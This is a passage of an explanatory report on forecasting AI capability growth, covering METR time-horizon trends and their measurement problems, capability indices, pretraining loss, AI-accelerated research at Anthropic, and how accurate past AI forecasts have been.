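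A second change, in November 2026, introduced tasks far longer than the original ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse on new tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

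| Version | Tasks | Longest 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | About 50 minutes | 7 months (since 2019) |
| January 2026 | 228 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 7 months (since 2019), 4.3 months (since 2023) |
| November 2026 | New, harder tasks | Up to 27 hours | About 3.6 months |

Part of the apparent acceleration in the last column comes from changes to the tasks. In January METR remeasured 14 existing models on the revised set. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These shifts made the trend line steeper and cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new set is better and that it measures a slightly different quantity. The seven-month figure since 2019 stayed the same, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

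Some of the acceleration is probably real. The longest horizon grew from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 21 months, which is about five doublings, or one every 4.2 months. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have been under seven hours in November 2026. The 4.2-month figure is rough because the tasks at each end were different, but the old rate would fit only if the November estimate were about four times too high.

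A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already estimated about the same rate from the January data, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024. The post attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The November figure does not yet show a slowdown.

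### Extending the line

A horizon that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(m/D) in m months. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and compares the latest doubling time with the original one. Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours.

| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in November 2027 | About 270 hours | About 89 hours |
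| Horizon in November 2028 | About 2,700 hours | About 290 hours |
| Horizon reaches one working month | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of three after one year and by a factor of more than nine after two. After two years, the faster forecast is for tasks that take a person about 16 months, while the slower one is for tasks that take less than two months. Both use doubling times that METR has published, so a forecaster has to decide how much of the recent speed-up will last. Even the slower forecast is ahead of the original one by Kwa and colleagues, who expected horizons to pass a working month between late 2028 and early 2031.

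An error in the level of the horizons affects the forecast less. If every horizon were ten times too long, AI would reach any given length one year later at the faster rate and almost two years later at the slower rate. This is why Kwa and colleagues were willing to forecast with measurements they admitted could be badly off. The argument works only if the error is about the same for old and new models, because an error that grows over time changes the slope.

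### How good are the measurements?

Everything else is measured against the time tasks take people, and for long tasks those times are mostly estimates. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people successfully completing only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of all 228 tasks lack a usable measured time.

More human timings are hard to get, partly because people often fail the tasks. Only 286 of the 558 timed attempts at HCAST tasks in the first paper succeeded. Timings are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, estimates that timing each of 50 new 32-hour tasks twice would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

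The estimates for the best models are very imprecise because there are few long tasks. In January METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an error range from just under 3 hours to about 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, says that the benchmark was nearly saturated. A model's horizon is the task length at which it starts to fail about half the time, and a model that passes almost every task produces too few failures to estimate that length precisely. In May 2026 METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The 27-hour figure therefore required new tasks, so the earliest and latest figures in the series come from different tests.

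Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the estimated time horizons more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published in November 2026 by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the series with the human times as uncertain estimates, whereas METR treats them as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that many skilled people fail.

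ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, though METR has the data to check. If it did, the times for those tasks would be too short. Because those tasks matter most for the newest models, the real growth would then be faster than the chart shows.

People fail some tasks too, so a 50% success rate may not be the right standard for models. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with people by finding the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR hired. That length doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. METR gives human success rates little weight because its participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. If they gave up early, models would appear to overtake people at lengths where a motivated person would still do better, which could explain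 much of the 1.9-month figure.

### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. If so, going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set. They estimated the shape of the relation between human time and difficulty from the data, requiring only that longer tasks never be easier on average and that the shape be the same for every model.

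The relation between task length and difficulty for AI models was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a typical 2-minute one. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase takes a much larger improvement, so equal distances on METR's chart do not always represent equal amounts of progress.

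The new curves also predicted success better than METR's on tasks left out of the fitting. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's horizons. The chart may therefore be a good record of how fast ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

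Forecasts depend more on the range above one day than on the flat stretch at a few minutes. The researchers see no reason for longer tasks to follow the same straight line. Suppose that tasks of 30 to 300 hours are all about equally hard for AI, perhaps because anyone who can keep a project in order for a week can also do so for two months. Horizons would then jump from 27 hours to 270 with little improvement in the models. If difficulty instead rose steeply over that range, horizons could stall while the models kept improving at the usual rate. The extrapolation to 270 hours assumes neither will happen, and only long tasks with good measurements of how long people take could test that.

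### Has growth begun to level off?

Many technologies improve along an S-shaped curve, in which progress speeds up until a midpoint, then slows and levels off. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit such a curve at least as well as an exponential one. Their curve, fitted to the 15 leading models released up to November 2025, had its midpoint on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow.

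The S-curve did fit those points much better, with an average squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential curve. But that comparison measures errors in minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A prediction that is 10% off for a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting 10 minutes for a 5-minute horizon adds only 25. METR fits its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves were fitted with different objectives and are not directly comparable.

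They also offer a reason to expect a slowdown. In their account, gains from larger models and more data levelled off around late 2024, but growth continued because developers had begun to train models to reason through a problem before answering, which multiplied what the underlying models could do. If each breakthrough starts a new S-curve as the last one flattens, overall progress can look like steady exponential growth, but it stops when the breakthroughs stop.

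Later measurements rule out the single S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its maximum at its midpoint, here around June 2025. METR had put the horizons of models released around then at about one and a half to two hours, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 measured 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, though the error range was too wide to be sure it had passed the ceiling. METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, with an estimate of about 12 hours. Even the bottom of that range, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. By November the best horizon, measured on harder tasks, was about seven times the ceiling or more.

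The account of successive breakthroughs is harder to refute. Ge and colleagues' two-part version put the midpoint for reasoning at 6 June 2026, so most of the slowdown it predicts would still lie ahead. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November counts against it, but a rate fitted over many months would barely reflect a change since June. Ge and colleagues said they were not making a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are.

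METR gives two reasons on its page for not fitting an S-curve. It has seen no evidence that growth is slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential curve, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. The three-to-four-hour ceiling is a good example of the second problem. In the first paper, an exponential curve also fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that grows even faster and becomes infinite at a fixed date.

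The second reply also works against METR's extrapolation. If nobody can tell the early part of an S-curve from an exponential, a good exponential fit so far is little evidence that growth won't level off. Since early 2025, people who predicted another doubling or two have done better than people who predicted a ceiling. But going from 27 hours to 270 would take more than three doublings, on tasks longer than almost any that METR has timed a person doing.

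## Do other measures of AI progress show the same trend?

METR's time horizons come from a few hundred tasks, most of them in software. A capability index covers a wider range of tests, using a model's scores on many benchmarks to estimate a single number with no maximum. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, and METR has an index called MCI.

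### How an index joins many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind ECI. Every model has an ability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability, and it is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. Here are the predicted scores of two invented models on three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 2:

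| | Easy (D = 0) | Medium (D = 1.5) | Hard (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model (C = 1) | 88% | 27% | 2% |
| Newer model (C = 2.5) | 99% | 88% | 27% |

Suppose the older model never took the hard benchmark and the newer one never took the easy one. Comparing the older model's 88% on the easy benchmark with the newer model's 27% on the hard one would make the older model look better. The medium benchmark, which both models took, corrects this. The older model scored 27% on it and the newer one 88%, which the formula converts into a gap of 1.5 units in the newer model's favor. The newer model's 27% on the hard benchmark then gives that benchmark's difficulty.

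Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores that covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted all the scores at once. The scale's zero is arbitrary, and they set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force the estimated abilities to rise steadily over time.

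### What a point on the scale means

On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a year of progress at this rate would take a model from 50% to 75%, or from 95% to 98%. ECI uses a different scale, so one ECI point is not equal to one of these units.

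A model with a higher overall index score isn't necessarily better at every task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than expected from its overall score, while several Claude models did worse than expected on a benchmark that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A school that wants a model to read diagrams could therefore choose badly if it picked the one with the highest overall score.

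A straight line on the index also doesn't show whether ability is growing steadily or exponentially. If we replace every ability score C with e^C, GPT-4's 1.60 becomes about 5, GPT-5's 2.65 becomes about 14, and a straight line over time becomes an exponential curve. If we rewrite the formula to match, it predicts exactly the same benchmark scores, so we can't use the data to determine which scale measures "real" ability. To claim that growth is exponential, we need a unit with a meaning outside the index, such as hours of work.

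Ho and colleagues relate their scores to METR's time horizons. The fit is good (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect), and a year's gain of 0.55 units corresponds to multiplying the horizon by about 7.6, or doubling it roughly every four months. This is only partly independent support for METR's trend, since developers train their models on the kinds of tasks that both measures use. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a page of LessWrong posts, adds that people write new benchmarks in response to progress, which might itself make an index appear to rise in a straight line.

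### The forecast for 2028

Extending the line by three years gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, an increase three times as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues convert this score to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their published formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of work around the clock or 48 weeks of 40 hours. Neither matches the 17 weeks, so the figure in weeks is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

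After one year, the forecast looks reasonable. The same line and formula give a horizon of about 39 hours for November 2026, and METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours that month. At a four-month doubling time, that is about two months behind the forecast.

The forecast depends on whatever drives the trend continuing at the same pace, which has not always happened. A line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year, when developers began to release models that reason before answering. The best-fitting break in the historical data is in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units.

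Epoch AI compared four measures of progress and found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, except on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on work under such tight limits. If so, the speed-up was partly specific to the kinds of work developers were training models to do.

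Some apparent speed-ups are noise. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. When progress did double in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. A detection is therefore a reason to look for other evidence.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled in speed?

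The most detailed evidence from other measures is about Anthropic, which let METR staff examine internal data and interview about 15 employees between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on AECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

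That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this estimate may be lower because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

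Anthropic's models may have begun improving faster, or they may have made a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could be explained by one jump at Mythos with no other change, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump and a faster trend, and found that growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fit well.

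On dprkay's reading of the chart, AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year. AECI will rise by about 58 points over the next two years if the speed-up lasts, but by only about 30 if last year's extra 14 points were a single jump and growth returns to the old rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". dprkay points out that one Anthropic researcher's preferred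 explanation appears in the report only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

METR is partly independent of Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models. Its judgement is therefore some evidence, but it doesn't replace the missing data.

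The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). On ECI, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but their rate of improvement also about doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough to cause it.

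This is a serious objection to the 80% figure, since it explains both companies' trends with one cause. It also leads to a different forecast, because a new training method might double the rate once, while AI that helps build better AI could keep increasing it. Another speed-up at Anthropic without a comparable change in training would favour METR's explanation.

### Why training loss shows a different break

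OpenAI has published a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same data from OpenAI's own code. He proposed that companies use loss, along with other measures, to set common limits on how fast they advance.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the probability a model typically assigns to the correct next token was rising by about 2% a year and is now rising at about 17% a year. The second line covers only part of 2026, and METR has since widened its estimate of the speedup to between four and ten times, depending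 on how it fits the trend.

ECI and MCI show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible reason from a METR research note of 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they reason towards an answer over many tokens. Both abilities raise benchmark scores, but only the first lowers the loss.

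Suppose that better prediction adds 1 point to an index in one year and better reasoning adds 9, and that the next year they add 7 and 3. The index rises by 10 points in both years, although the contribution of better prediction has grown sevenfold. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its full reports.

Evidence from Anthropic supports part of it. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan also reports that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on ECI and other measures but hardly changed the loss.

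OpenAI may also have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied the research it had accumulated and used computing power it already had. Anthropic's loss curve fits this account fairly well. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different data, so their loss values can't be compared directly.

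If gw is right, a forecaster who extends OpenAI's 2026 line will overestimate future progress. Either way, an index is probably the better guide to social effects, because people use models once all their training is done. But an index can fail to show an improvement in pretraining if progress in reasoning slows at the same time.

### What drives the trend, and what could bend it

Forecasters can also look at what goes into AI development. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment useful for near-term forecasts, since the first follows from hardware economics and the second reflects informed bets by people with money at stake. Ho and colleagues relate a model's ability to the computing power F used to train it:

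C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with computing power, and b measures the quality of the algorithms used to train the model. Ho and colleagues estimate k at about 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. At that value, ten times the computing power adds about 0.39 units, or roughly eight months of progress at the usual rate.

Better algorithms add about 0.30 units a year, which means the computing power needed for a given score falls about sixfold each year. The remaining 0.25 of the yearly 0.55 units comes from growth in computing power, which by the same formula multiplies by about 4.5 each year. These figures are rough, since estimates of the yearly reduction from better algorithms ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50 across the three model families.

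Under the central estimates, progress would slow to a little over half its usual speed if training compute stopped growing. It could slow further because some algorithms may work only at larger scales, which would leave developers with fewer new ones to find.

Spending on computing power depends partly on revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the revenue growth of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in the first months of 2026. This acceleration could come from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Combined growth can speed up even if neither company's growth does. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their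 combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Combined growth would keep speeding up only until the second company dominated, and only if that company could sustain its own rate.

Other inputs may be nearing their limits. dprkay estimates that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, and notes that companies can't train new experts quickly. Reinforcement learning may already use too much of the training compute for its share to double again. By mid-August 2026, the tenth of OpenAI researchers who used AI most were each using at least $7,500 worth of AI output a day, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay expects that usage can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable.

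### How much does AI speed up AI research?

AI's help with research could outweigh these limits. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in the organisation's *Notes* (July 2026) that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher gets done.

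How much faster coding speeds up a project depends on how much of the work is coding. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

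*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback into three links. A better model supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. Progress accelerates only if the whole loop is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

Suppose each 10-point gain on an index takes 50% more research effort than the last. If each gain also lets a company do 50% more research a year, the gains arrive at a steady pace. If each gain lets the company do 80% more, the next gain takes about 17% less time. If each lets it do only 20% more, the next takes 25% longer.

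Davidson concludes from METR's findings that better models supply much more research labour than he had thought. He is less sure how much that labour achieves, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. A shortage of computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson thinks the evidence "could still go either way" on whether progress will keep accelerating.

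Mowshowitz is more alarmed and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. METR saw no significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, a finding also reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But METR was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

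Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed that threshold.

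## How accurate have past forecasts of AI capability been?

Many forecasts of AI progress have reached their target dates since 2021, and people have publicly graded them. It is too early to check forecasts about AI that builds its own successors.

### How to score a probability

Because a single result says little about a forecaster's skill, graders average over many forecasts. The most common rule for doing so is the Brier score, the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes:

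B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Under this rule, forecasters get the lowest, and so best, average score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecaster who says 10% will score 0.09 on average, one who says 0% will score 0.10, and one who says 30% will score 0.13.

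Many forecasting questions about AI have numerical answers, such as the best score on a benchmark by a certain date. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible values, and we can later check where the result fell. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one result in 20 should be above their 95th percentile.

### Benchmark forecasts since 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first set with the results.

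| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected the best score to pass 50% in 2025, but it did so in 2022. The results on MATH and MMLU both fell in the far tails of the forecast distributions.

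Unlucky timing and software limits explain little of the forecasters' error. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast 2026 MATH scores with no limit on the range. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

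Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were too aggressive. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which did much better. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the results fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did.

Hypermind's forecasters were again far off on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out in advance that combining the advances in two existing models should give 74.2%. At least part of the error came from ignoring known results, which is easier to fix than failing to foresee new ones.

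A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, examined a separate Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and also found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks.

### What superforecasters and experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute held the largest graded forecasting tournament in 2022, with 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records on other topics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

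| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, those probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

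The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Their low AI forecasts therefore don't seem to come from general pessimism about technology.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat the mechanical rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's but still didn't beat extending the trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which suits mechanical rules, so the result supports extrapolation in AI less than it first appears to.

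The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked for the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

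The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, as METR first found, the 50% horizon of 27 hours measured in November implies an 80% horizon of a little over five hours, less than one doubling short of eight. The superforecasters were closer than the experts on this question, so they aren't always less accurate.

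The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the group averages, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Opinions on that benchmark varied widely, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* found that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on its hard problems by 2030.

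### Yearly surveys

Short-range forecasts by people who follow AI closely have been more accurate. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly its newsletter readers and social media followers, to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
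|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two of these forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The first three starting scores in the table include the results of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Before o3, the best FrontierMath score was 2%, and some participants answered before the organisers had updated the figures.

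Half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even this group underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

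Participants who expected such machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected the machines later. Someone can forecast next year's scores well and still be wrong about when AI will replace workers, because that date also depends on how well the scores reflect the ability to do real jobs.

According to Todd, the median forecast in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast that would have a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up.

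Other long-range forecasts have changed too quickly to inspire much confidence. Sarma and colleagues note that between two surveys a year apart, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

An older survey was more accurate. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the predictions six years later and judged the researchers "just right" overall. By then, AI had begun to write school essays but had not yet mastered folding laundry or the video game Angry Birds.

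The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts for the years since 2018. That record is hard to interpret without knowing how bold the predictions were, since someone who predicted only that models would improve could be right every year.

Famous predictions, unlike the tournament forecasts, have often expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public claims about AI, and four of the five it had settled by September were wrong. They include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The correct one predicted the Olympiad gold medal. Todd finds that company leaders have been only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months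 and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months, though that correction would not have made Hinton's prediction right.

### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027, then speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent (far more capable than any human) by the end of that year. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its overall timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

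A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, so *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the pace of real progress with the scenario's. It put the pace of measurable progress in 2025 at about 65%, where 100% means that the world is keeping up with the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to about 75% in July 2026.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
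|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure of 65% is averaged across categories because seven of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. The grade for time horizons is ambiguous because the published graph contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph but 104% of the pace in a typical run of the underlying model. The lower figure seems the fairer grade for the public forecast, since readers saw the graph.

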